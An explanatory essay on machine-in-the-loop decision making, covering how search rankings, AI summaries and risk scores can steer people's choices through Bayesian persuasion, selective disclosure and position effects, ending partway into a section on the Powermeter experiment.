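# Machine-in-the-Loop Decision Making: How the Information a System Presents Can Bias the Human Who Decides

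## What it means for a machine to inform a human decision

A machine-in-the-loop decision is one that a person makes using information a machine has selected, ordered, summarised or scored. Examples include a traveller booking a hotel from a ranked list and a judge ruling on bail after reading a computer-generated risk score. The person makes the final choice, but the machine has prepared some or all of what they know about the options, and they might have chosen differently if that information had been prepared differently.

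### From a query to a treatment

Suppose a patient with an injured knee must choose between surgery and a course of exercises. She types a question into Google, reads for ten minutes, and then tells her doctor she wants the operation. Nobody pressed her to choose it, but the search system acted at several points between her question and her decision.

A search engine first retrieves pages from an index of material collected in advance, so a page outside the index cannot appear, however well it would have answered the patient's question. An article on search engine bias from InformIT points out that engines omit some pages entirely, "deliberately or accidentally", and index only part of others. The article also rejects the industry's claim that these operations run without human intervention, because people decide which data to collect and how to present them. It still defends the resulting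 bias as necessary and desirable. An engine that favoured no page over another could not answer a question. Omission is the hardest of the system's actions for the patient to notice, because she has no occasion to doubt a page she never saw.

The system must also put the pages in some order, and if surgical clinics fill the top of the list, she will reach the physiotherapists only by scrolling.

Wording can also influence a decision, and it matters more now that many searchers see a written answer before any link. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google's Gemini AI models write summaries from indexed web pages, and these appear with links at or near the top of the search results and reach more than 2 billion users a month. Not every query produces a summary, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature, examines when one appears separately from the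 quality of its sources and the fidelity of its claims. Writing a summary involves choices that listing links does not. "Most patients recover without surgery" and "some patients need surgery" can both be true of the same evidence, but a patient who reads only the first may well lean toward a different decision than one who reads only the second.

The answer can also contain advertising. Schwartz (2026) reported in October, in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, that Google had opened the advertising space in its AI summaries and its separate AI Mode to "certain pharmaceutical products". Someone who asks about a painful knee could therefore see a drug advertisement within the feature that describes the treatments.

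The patient's doctor also works with prepared information, often condensed further into a score or a recommendation. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) imagine a physician who prescribes oral steroids for pain from a knee injury. Because the patient has diabetes, the software suggests that she reconsider. She may keep the prescription because the pain is acute and relieving it comes first, or she may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change it.

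The timing of that suggestion is a design choice separate from its content. In *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop*, Clark, Ross and colleagues built two writing aids that handle this differently. Their story-writing program inserted a machine-written sentence into the text box every other turn, and the writer had to deal with it, if only by deleting it, before going on. Their slogan-writing program made suggestions only when the writer asked and put them in a separate column, where the writer could ignore them. Similarly, a medical alert with the same wording can appear before the physician has formed a view or after she has typed the prescription, and it can block the screen or sit in a corner.

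### Who is in whose loop

"Human in the loop" usually describes a person checking or correcting a machine's process, rather than a machine informing a person's decision. In control engineering, the loop is the cycle in which a system observes the state of things, acts and observes again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls a system human-in-the-loop when it takes no action without a human's approval, and human-on-the-loop when it acts independently while a person watches its status and offers guidance. In machine learning, the phrase more often refers to training, in which people label the examples a model finds difficult, or correct its errors, so that the model improves.

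With a machine in the loop, a person runs the process and the machine contributes to it. Clark and colleagues proposed "machine-in-the-loop" in March 2018 in explicit contrast with human-in-the-loop machine learning, where the roles are reversed. In their scheme, the writer supplies some context and the machine returns a suggestion. The writer can repeat this exchange as often as they like and controls the final text.

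Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, brought the idea from creative writing to criminal justice under the name "algorithm-in-the-loop", a phrase engineers had already used for simulation and modelling. They studied risk assessments, which predict statistically whether a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court or be arrested again. Researchers had worked hard to make these predictions accurate and fair. Green and Chen objected that a judge, not the risk assessment, decides whether to release or detain a defendant. They argued that the score's accuracy therefore matters only indirectly, and that researchers need to test whether judges decide more accurately and fairly when they have the score. They supported the argument with experiments on how laypeople use such scores.

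Later that year, Green and Chen turned the framework into three standards in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm are performing, and adjust how much they rely on it accordingly. They should also use it without bias regarding race, gender or other sensitive attributes. A developer cannot check any of these by testing the model alone, because each concerns what a person does with the output.

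In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that the way institutions combine the two arrangements creates "an empty cycle of oversight". An institution brings in an algorithm because human judgement is faulty, then asks the same humans, such as the judge who receives the score, to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Natarajan and colleagues distinguish the arrangements by asking who holds the authority to decide and whether the activity would exist without the machine. Doctors treated knees before they had software, so the steroid alert is an intervention in a human process. A video recommender is not, because the system selects what to show and uses people's flags on unsuitable clips as just one more input. Natarajan and colleagues apply these questions to tasks in several fields. In finance, they class fraud detection as automation, with humans confirming what the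 system flags, and investment advice as collaboration, because an adviser settles the strategy after reading the machine's analyses. They add that the two kinds of task are often nested. For example, checking for drug interactions is understood well enough to automate, but the diagnosis around it is not.

In the video example, the system chooses which clips to show, but the viewer chooses which one to watch, and the viewer's choice is a machine-in-the-loop decision. Web search also involves both kinds of decision. It therefore makes sense to classify particular decisions by particular people rather than whole products.

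Writers use "human in the loop" and "AI in the loop" inconsistently, so readers need to check who makes the decision in each case. *AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says "human in the loop" suggests a model that runs with minimal human influence, and urges practitioners to say "AI in the loop" instead. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, uses "human-in-the-loop" for cases where the human retains primary authority over the decision, which is close to what the Stanford announcement means by "AI in the loop".

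Some researchers would drop the loop metaphor altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find what may be one of its earliest uses in work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan on remotely operated machines. Sheridan's diagram shows a true loop, in which information travels from sensors to a controller, instructions travel back to the motors, and a human can join the circuit. Wilson and colleagues argue that in most decision systems, information arrives from many places and a decision comes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. They think the metaphor also confuses being kept "in the loop", which in everyday speech means being informed without being expected to act, with being part of a control loop, which exists to produce action. A company can exploit this confusion by advertising a human in the loop when that person only receives information, a practice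 the paper calls "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They also object to the reversed phrase, "computers in the loop", because they think it still implies a loop that doesn't exist and reduces many different ways of combining people and machines to a single dimension.

The criticism is strong against anyone who offers the phrase as a guarantee of safety. It is less forceful against Clark's group and Green and Chen, who used the phrase to mark whose decision it is. Some of these decisions also involve a modest loop, as when a patient reads search results, thinks of a better question and searches again, but a judge who sees one score once is not in a loop. "Machine-in-the-loop" is best read as a label for the division of labour. It does not imply that the person can see what the machine did or correct it.

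### Slant, baseline and steering

Slant is one-sidedness in what a system shows, measured against a stated baseline, which is an alternative presentation. The idea goes back at least to *Bias on the Web*, a 2002 article in *Communications of the ACM*. The article starts from a norm for how often, or how prominently, each item should appear in response to a query. A set of results is biased when some items exceed the norm and others fall short of it. Results can be biased even when all of them are relevant, because equally relevant ones may be missing. The article bases its norm on the pooled results of several search engines, so if one engine leaves out certain refrigerator brands that the others list, the omission counts as bias. Pooling is practical, but it cannot detect the omission of a brand that every engine leaves out.

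Calling a page slanted has no definite meaning unless the baseline is stated. Suppose seven of the ten links on the patient's page favour surgery. If half the links in a pool from several engines do so, her page slants 20 percentage points towards surgery. If the baseline is instead a reference list on which eight in ten links favour surgery, the same page slants 10 points the other way. Slant can also come from the order of the links. A page with five links for each treatment has no slant by frequency when compared with the pool, but it slants towards surgery by prominence if the five surgery links come first and the baseline mixes the two. Researchers dispute whether any baseline is neutral.

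Steering is a change in a person's decision caused by how a system presented the information, whether or not anyone intended it. It differs from slant, which is a property of the screen itself. If the patient chose surgery after seeing page A, the system steered her if she would have chosen exercises after seeing the baseline page, B, with everything else the same. Nobody can observe both choices, because she cannot read B as though she had never read A. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to one of the two pages. If 60 in 100 choose surgery after A and 50 in 100 after B, the presentation moved about 10 people in every 100 towards surgery on balance, though researchers cannot tell from the totals which people it moved.

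A heavily slanted page can steer nobody if its readers have already made up their minds. Steering can also happen without slant. If the physician sees an even-handed summary before she chooses a drug instead of afterwards, her choice may change even though the text is the same. Steering can also benefit the patient, as when the diabetes alert stops the physician from writing a dangerous prescription.

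The word "bias" is too broad to use here without qualification. It can mean a slanted display, such as the page weighted towards surgery. It can mean a person's prejudice, as when a judge takes a high risk score more seriously because the defendant is black. In psychology it often means a systematic error in judgement, such as giving a claim extra weight because it came first. A person free of prejudice can make this error even when the page is balanced. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines "algorithmic bias" by unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes tied to race, gender or other attributes. A results page that pushed every patient equally hard towards surgery would be slanted but would treat no group worse than another. These biases also need different remedies, since rearranging a page will not remove a judge's prejudice.

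Steering can be deliberate, as when a manufacturer pays to put its drug in front of people with sore knees. It can also be accidental, as when a search engine's software fails to collect a hospital's page on exercise therapy, and patients who would have found it persuasive choose surgery. Or it can be a by-product of some other goal. Engineers who tune a ranking to win clicks may rank dramatic accounts of operations above dull advice about stretching. Intention matters when someone has to assign blame or find a fix, but it doesn't affect the measurement. Comparing page A with page B gives the same result whether or not the person who arranged page A wanted to sell operations.

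## Why having the final say does not prevent steering

A person who makes the final choice can reject anything a machine shows her, so it is tempting to conclude that the machine cannot really change what she decides. The argument against that conclusion is short:

1. What a person chooses depends on what she believes about the options.
2. What she believes depends partly on the information she sees.
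3. The system controls part of that information.
4. So the system can change what she chooses, even though the choice remains hers.

The conclusion follows only if the information the system controls can change her belief enough to change her choice, which it will not do if her mind is already made up.

Few people would deny the premises, but some may reply that a sensible person allows for the source of her information. If that were enough to protect her, steering would work only on people who were careless or had believed a lie. Economists have examined this reply by working out what happens to someone who reasons without mistakes and never hears anything false.

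### A judge who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to be right and considers a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the paper assumes that she convicts.) She is "Bayesian", meaning that she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot lie or hide a result, but he can choose the investigation, including which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge sees which investigation he chose and what it found.

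The investigation is an information structure, a rule that determines, sometimes partly at random, which message the decision-maker sees in each state of the world. The states here are guilt and innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The test flags all 300 guilty people and 300 of the innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 400 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

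| What the judge receives | Convictions per 1,000 | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 300 |
| The full truth | 300 | 0 |
| The prosecutor's test | 600 | 300 |

Knowing that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions doesn't help the judge. She has already accounted for the innocent people it flags, and convicting a flagged defendant is still as good as acquitting. The result doesn't depend on how she breaks this tie. If the test flagged 299 innocent people instead of 300, a flagged defendant would be slightly more likely guilty than not, and she would convict all 599. The prosecutor cannot get more than 600 convictions, because a rational judge convicts flagged defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 300 defendants are guilty.

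*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) attributes the judge's compliance to trust, since a prosecutor who admits that some defendants are innocent is easier to believe when he accuses others. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the trust lasts only while false accusations do not outnumber true ones.

### The constraint and the method

Before the test, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3, which economists call her prior. Afterwards it is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. Those beliefs average to the prior:

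0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of beliefs "Bayes plausible" when it averages to the prior in this way. No investigation can raise a rational judge's belief on average, since anything that raises it in some cases must lower it in others. They also prove that this is the only restriction, so some test will produce any spread of beliefs with the right average. The probability that the test sends a message in a given state is the belief in that state that the message should produce, multiplied by how often the message should appear and divided by the prior probability of the state. For a flag, that gives 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 for the guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 for the innocent.

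The prosecutor benefits because the judge changes her action only when her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. Lowering that belief from 0.3 to 0 does him no harm, since she would have acquitted anyway, and raising it to 0.5 gets him a conviction. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender (the party who chooses the information) benefits whenever the receiver would not take the sender's favourite action by default and small changes in her belief would not change her action. Many everyday decisions meet the second condition because people choose between separate options, such as two hotels or two treatments.

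Concavification finds the sender's best result from a graph. Let v(p) be the probability of conviction when the judge's belief in guilt is p, so that v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. Suppose a test moves her from p to belief a with probability q, and to belief b otherwise. The most that the prosecutor can achieve is

V(p) = the largest value of q·v(a) + (1 − q)·v(b), subject to q·a + (1 − q)·b = p

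On the graph, V looks like a string stretched tight over the top of v. In this example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and then stays flat, so V(p) = 2p up to 0.5, and V(0.3) = 0.6. The sender gains wherever V lies above v. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a lecture text, explains that the prosecutor can gain if the judge would acquit on her prior alone, but no investigation improves his position once the prior reaches 0.5.

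The judge's reasoning does not depend on the prosecutor's motive. She would convict the same 600 people if a laboratory with no interest in the verdict supplied a cheap test that happened to make the same errors.

### How far the judge's case fits a machine

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to a rule and honestly reports the result. Without that commitment, he would flag everyone, a flag would carry no information, and the judge would acquit everyone. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives a general test for when a sender needs to commit, based on whether his best rule can work without randomizing. The prosecutor's best rule has to randomize, because it must flag some innocent defendants and not others.

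Commitment is more realistic than it sounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include a rating agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. Ranking software is similar because engineers write the rule before a query arrives. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so 60% is the highest conviction rate a prosecutor can get from a judge who knows the rule.

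But people who use search engines seldom know the rule, so the ceiling may not hold for them. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026), the judge learns only some statistics about how messages relate to guilt. She fills the gaps using a principle of insufficient reason, which roughly means spreading probability evenly over what she does not know. If one defendant in three is guilty, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most two thirds of cases under the standard model, but in every case if he can choose which statistics to disclose.

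### True facts, one-sided selection

A flag on an innocent defendant looks rather like an error, so in the next example every displayed fact is true. Suppose ten equally good trials have compared surgery with exercises for a patient's knee injury. Each trial has a 70% chance of favouring surgery if surgery is the better treatment, and a 30% chance if exercises are better. The patient starts with even odds that surgery is better. Each trial that favours surgery multiplies those odds by 7/3, and each trial that favours exercises multiplies them by 3/7.

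Four trials favoured surgery and six favoured exercises. If she read all ten, she would put the probability that surgery is better at about 16%. Instead she reads a page that describes only three trials, all of which favoured surgery. If she treats the three as a fair sample, her estimate rises to about 93%, even though the page describes each trial accurately.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost. Even if every figure on such a chart is right, the buyer has reason to wonder which models and assumptions it leaves out.

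### What a sceptical reader can infer from silence

The patient wrongly treated the three trials as a fair sample. Suppose she knows that ten exist and that the page's owner sells operations. He would presumably have included any others that favoured surgery, so she concludes that the remaining seven favoured exercises. Her belief in surgery is then about 3%, which is worse for the owner than if she had read all ten trials. He therefore adds the fourth favourable trial. She now concludes that the other six favoured exercises, and her belief in surgery is 16%, the same as if she had read them all.

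In the process economists call unravelling, the seller of the best product discloses its quality because silence would group it with worse ones. The best of the remaining sellers then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. If the buyer takes every report seriously and allows for the salesman's motives, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges. Buyers can also draw conclusions from vague claims. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much.

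Unravelling makes one-sided selection harmless only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that his model takes this to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. The patient would need to know that ten trials exist. A search engine leaves nearly everything out of its first page, so she can infer almost nothing from the absence of any one document.

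Unravelling also fails when the seller may not have the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent otherwise, so the buyer cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. If half of all products are good and one test in five is inconclusive, a silent seller's product still has a one-in-six chance of being good. If the test always gave an answer, silence would mean that the product was bad.

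Disclosure can also be incomplete when the reader has only a few options, because the seller has no reason to disclose a fact that would improve the reader's opinion without changing her choice.

Finally, the reader has to be suspicious enough of missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player holds private information and can disclose it or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of this silence. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld information accordingly.

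### When attention runs out

Selection can matter even when no information is missing, if the reader cannot take it all in. Milgrom describes a version where the salesman has several facts but the buyer can absorb only a smaller number, k. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Neither player makes a mistake, but the buyer still doesn't learn the other facts.

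The same thing happens to a patient who has time to read only three trials and knows that the page leads with the three most favourable to surgery. She learns only that at least three of the ten trials favoured it. That is almost certain if surgery is better, but it also has about a 62% chance of happening if exercises are better, so it is weak evidence. Her belief that surgery is better rises from 50% to about 62%. She has correctly allowed for how the page selected the trials, but she still leans towards surgery, when the full evidence would have lowered her belief to 16%. Over many such questions her beliefs would average out to her starting point, as Bayes plausibility requires, but that does little to help her decide about this knee.

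If she stops after three trials, listing the other seven further down the page has the same effect on her as omitting them, so it matters how far down a list people look and click. Stopping early can be sensible, since reading takes time. Kamenica's (2019) review, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, connects Bayesian persuasion with research on rational inattention, which treats information as something people need time or effort to obtain.

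### What it takes to resist

One defence against steering is to consult another source. A judge who has just seen a flag is exactly on the threshold between acquitting and convicting, so Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more information would help her. But the prosecutor can anticipate this. Kamenica describes Matyskova's result that, when receivers can pay to investigate further, the analysis can consider only cases in which they never do. The threat of investigation cannot help the sender, but it can leave the receiver better or worse off.

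Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, cite an earlier result by Milgrom and Roberts that rival senders will bring out the truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known and can prove it. But they also construct a case where competition keeps people ignorant. Two companies each sell a drug that has a one-in-five chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. Each company either lets patients find out whether its own drug suits them or reveals nothing.

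If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals the facts about its drug, its share drops to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because patients who learn that the first drug will not suit them turn to the other. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent, although both would sell more if both revealed. This no longer happens if each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each sender alone must be able to supply as much information as all of them could together. When that holds, competition cannot leave people with less information than collusion would.

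Other work is more encouraging about competition:

- Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that more competition tends to bring out more information when senders can choose from a very wide range of tests.
- In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals for one customer disclose more as their number grows, though disclosure becomes complete only in the limit of infinitely many.
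- *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) lets the receiver pick one sender after all of them have committed to their rules. She gets the whole benefit of the information if the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) studied this question in the laboratory. With one sender, the players behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. The sender used a noisy test, and the receiver followed its result. Two senders who disclosed in turn together revealed more than one sender did, but still not everything.

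In practice, someone at a screen needs a second source that is separate from the first. A second query to the same search engine uses the same index and ranking rule, and a machine-written summary of the results may do so too. The person also needs time to read the rival source. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, but this assumption fits poorly with a reader who stops at the third link.

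The judge in the example already discounts the sender's known interest. This protects her from being fooled about the average case, but she still convicts 60% of defendants. Even this discounting requires her to know which way the sender leans and how the rule works. Starting with a different opinion from the sender's is not a reliable defence either. Kamenica reports Alonso and Camara's finding that, in a broad class of cases, a sender can almost always gain from designing the information even when the two parties begin with different beliefs.

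The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many people are insufficiently sceptical because they lack repeated feedback. The patient has one knee operation and never finds out how the exercises would have gone. A judge who detains a defendant before trial cannot observe whether that person would have come back to court. Even perfect feedback would only teach a judge that half of flagged defendants turn out to be guilty, which the rational judge believed from the start.

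The remaining option is to ignore the system altogether. Milgrom's sales model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman, expecting this, says nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside as unreasonable because the buyer would have to disregard even precise and relevant facts. In the courtroom, the judge makes 300 errors per 1,000 whether or not she ignores the test. She would do much better if she could commit in advance to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note, that threat would force the prosecutor to reveal the full truth. But the threat has to be credible, and the prosecutor has to care about this particular judge. One patient who refuses to use a search engine can't put that kind of pressure on it, and she loses whatever it would have found for her.

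### Size, frequency and harm

None of this shows that steering is common or large. The prosecutor's 60% is the most he could achieve, and it depends heavily on the prior. If one defendant in ten were guilty, he could get convictions in at most 20% of cases. The gain can also become arbitrarily small when the receiver has very many options, according to Kamenica and Gentzkow. Kamenica adds that finding the best rule is, in general, computationally very hard, so a real system may fall well short of the maximum.

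Applying the model to an actual system is harder still. In *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post on persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The judge has only two states to consider, but a patient reading about her knee has an unmanageable number. The theory can therefore show that steering is possible, but only experiments can show how many patients a given page will sway.

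Steering is not always harmful, because good information changes decisions too. With the full truth, the judge convicts 300 defendants instead of none, and all the convictions are correct. That counts as steering when the baseline is no information, but nobody would want to prevent it. A sender with his own interests can also have reason to be candid. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician. If the lobbyist's preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, his best choice is a study that reveals everything.

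Partial information can be better for everyone than full information. Kamenica suggests that Google could reduce congestion by giving drivers imprecise traffic reports, and that everyone might gain if a planner revealed only part of what it knew about banks' solvency. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and campaigners who use personal data to choose which facts to show each person. Both they and the people they target can benefit, but the outcome depends on how much competition there is, whether people are wary of the data collection, and whether firms can also personalise prices.

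The prosecutor's test is harder to evaluate. The judge is exactly as accurate with it as she would be with no information, but instead of acquitting 300 guilty people, she convicts 300 innocent people, who are worse off as a result. On average, a rational receiver cannot do worse with information than without it, because she could always disregard it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore regard systematic harm to receivers as a sign that those receivers are not fully rational.

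## How the order of search results directs attention and clicks

A patient who searches for information about knee surgery and has time for three links will mostly read results near the top of the page. The ranking has to change what she reads before it can change what she believes about the surgery. Researchers measure this first step using the position effect, which is the change in clicks or choices caused by moving an item within a list without changing the item.

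### Being seen and being chosen

A click requires two things: the searcher has to look at a result, and then she has to find it worth opening. The examination model treats these as separate probabilities and multiplies them:

P(click) = P(she looks at that position) × P(the result attracts a click once seen)

In the simplest model, the probability that a searcher looks at a result depends only on its position, and the probability that they click on it once they see it depends only on the result itself. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first position and 30% look at the fifth, and 40% of the people who see a page about surgery click on it. In first place, the page gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of searchers. In fifth place, it gets clicks from 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so moving it from fifth to first triples its clicks.

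A website's records contain only the product of the two probabilities, so they don't show whether a page gets fewer clicks because fewer people see it or because it appeals to fewer of those who do. If 36% of searchers click the surgery page in first place and 12% click a page about exercises in fifth, the two pages may be equally appealing and differ only in how many people see them. Or 90% of searchers may see both pages, and the exercise page may appeal to only 13% of them. Search engines try to put the best results first, so some of the extra clicks at the top reflect quality, and a searcher who follows the ranking may be acting sensibly.

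Swapping the two pages shows how much of the gap comes from position and how much from the pages. If the exercise page gets 36% in first place, the whole gap is due to position. If it still gets 12%, the whole gap is due to the pages.

### What searchers look at

Eye-tracking measures the first probability directly. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to use Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, while a camera recorded where their eyes paused. They obtained full recordings for 29 students.

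The students looked at the first two results about equally often and at the third much less. Attention fell again after the fifth or sixth result, where most of them would have had to scroll. Many students had seen very little when they made their choice. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the sixth in 4%. (The true figures are probably a little higher, because the equipment missed some glances.)

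*Eyetracking in Online Search*, by Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, reviews this and similar studies. People typically viewed three or four results, spent less than two seconds on each, and went past the first ten less than 5% of the time. In one study, only about a fifth of eye paths strictly followed the ranking, while roughly two thirds jumped around. The probability of looking at a position is therefore an average over people with quite different habits.

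### Attention and trust

The Cornell students clicked the first result far more often than the second, although they looked at both about equally. Perhaps the first result was usually better, or the students trusted Google to put the better one first.

To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second phase with 22 students and secretly reordered the results for some of them. Software between the students' computers and Google kept the original order for one group, swapped the top two results for another, and reversed the whole page for a third. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. The table pools the searches from the normal and swapped groups in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

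| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First looked more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Both looked equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second looked more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance clearly mattered, since the students were most likely to choose the second result when it was the more relevant of the two. But even then they chose the first more often. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias" and conclude that the students had substantial trust in Google's ability to judge relevance.

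Trust may not be the whole explanation. The first phase suggests that students often clicked the first result without looking at the second, in which case they were not choosing between the two. The sample is also small, with usable eye recordings for only 16 students in the second phase, five or six per group. Each student contributed several searches, so the clicks are not independent.

The reversed page made students more careful. They looked at more results, and the average position of the result they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03, but they still clicked results that the judges considered less relevant. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with largely the same researchers, and adds that students who saw degraded results succeeded less often despite their extra scrutiny. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell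 U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), students spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over a reversed page, against 6.5 seconds for a normal one. They spent 5.8 seconds on a page with only the top two results swapped, so this smaller change did not make them more careful.

A later replication, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski), found less deference to Google's ranking. It repeated the three conditions in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's best result received up to 80% of first clicks when it was at the top, about 55% when it was second, and about 50% when the order was reversed and it was at the bottom. Position affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance predicted their clicks much better than position did.

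Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people had become better at searching, or that their participants, many of whom studied library and information management, were unusually skilled. The method may also have contributed, because the participants rated the results themselves after finishing each task, and someone who has just found the answer on a page is likely to rate that page as relevant. In the Cornell study, other people rated the results.

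Attention and trust call for different remedies. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) gives both explanations for the popularity of top results: people may be saving effort, or they may read a high rank as a sign of expertise. Results that are easier to compare at a glance would help a searcher who is saving effort, but one who trusts the ranking may see every result and still defer to it.

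Glick, Richards and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?*, tried to separate the effect of a result's position from that of its quality, using records from Microsoft's Bing. They chose four searches, including "phone numbers" and "free movies", for which the order of the websites had fluctuated over three months for reasons that seemed unrelated to quality. Users clicked on one directory, phonenumber.com, 29.5% of the time when it appeared first and 16.8% of the time when it appeared second. Across the four searches, moving from first to second cut the odds of a click by between one third and two thirds.

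Glick and colleagues then asked which websites gained most from a high position. If people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the website's, well-known sites should gain less, because people already trust them. If a high position mainly brings attention, well-known sites should gain more, because people who notice them are more likely to click. The results leaned towards the first explanation but varied between searches, and the researchers call the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Microsoft, then a competitor of Google, supplied the data and helped fund the work.

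### Randomising the order

Researchers can never be certain that natural fluctuations in a ranking are unrelated to quality, but randomising the order removes this doubt. If results are ordered at random, then over many searches those in first place are no better on average than those in tenth, so any difference in clicks must come from position.

The difference shrinks when researchers do this, but it doesn't disappear. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a company that helps customers find professionals and that randomised part of its ranking over an extended period. Position had a large effect, concentrated in the first few places, but the effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from ordinary records. The company had been giving too much credit to professionals who won customers from low positions, because it had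 overestimated how much a low position reduced their chances.

*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) examined shuffled lists of recommended research papers. Higher positions still attracted more clicks, but the most relevant paper attracted 29% more clicks on average than was usual for the position it landed in. Readers were influenced by both the order and their own judgment of the papers.

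Some recent studies still do not separate the effect of position from that of quality. In *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), the click rate falls from 16.5% for the first product in a list to 4.0% for the tenth, but nobody randomised the order. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, where workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth job in a list than the first. The experiment varied which jobs appeared but not their order, so the paper warns against treating the decline as a causal effect. Given what the marketplace company found, the true position effects are probably smaller than these gaps.

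### The Powermeter experiment

Most experiments that randomise rankings are run by the companies that produce the rankings. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran one on Google without its cooperation. They built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranged results on the user's screen, to measure Google's performative power, which is roughly how much a platform could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

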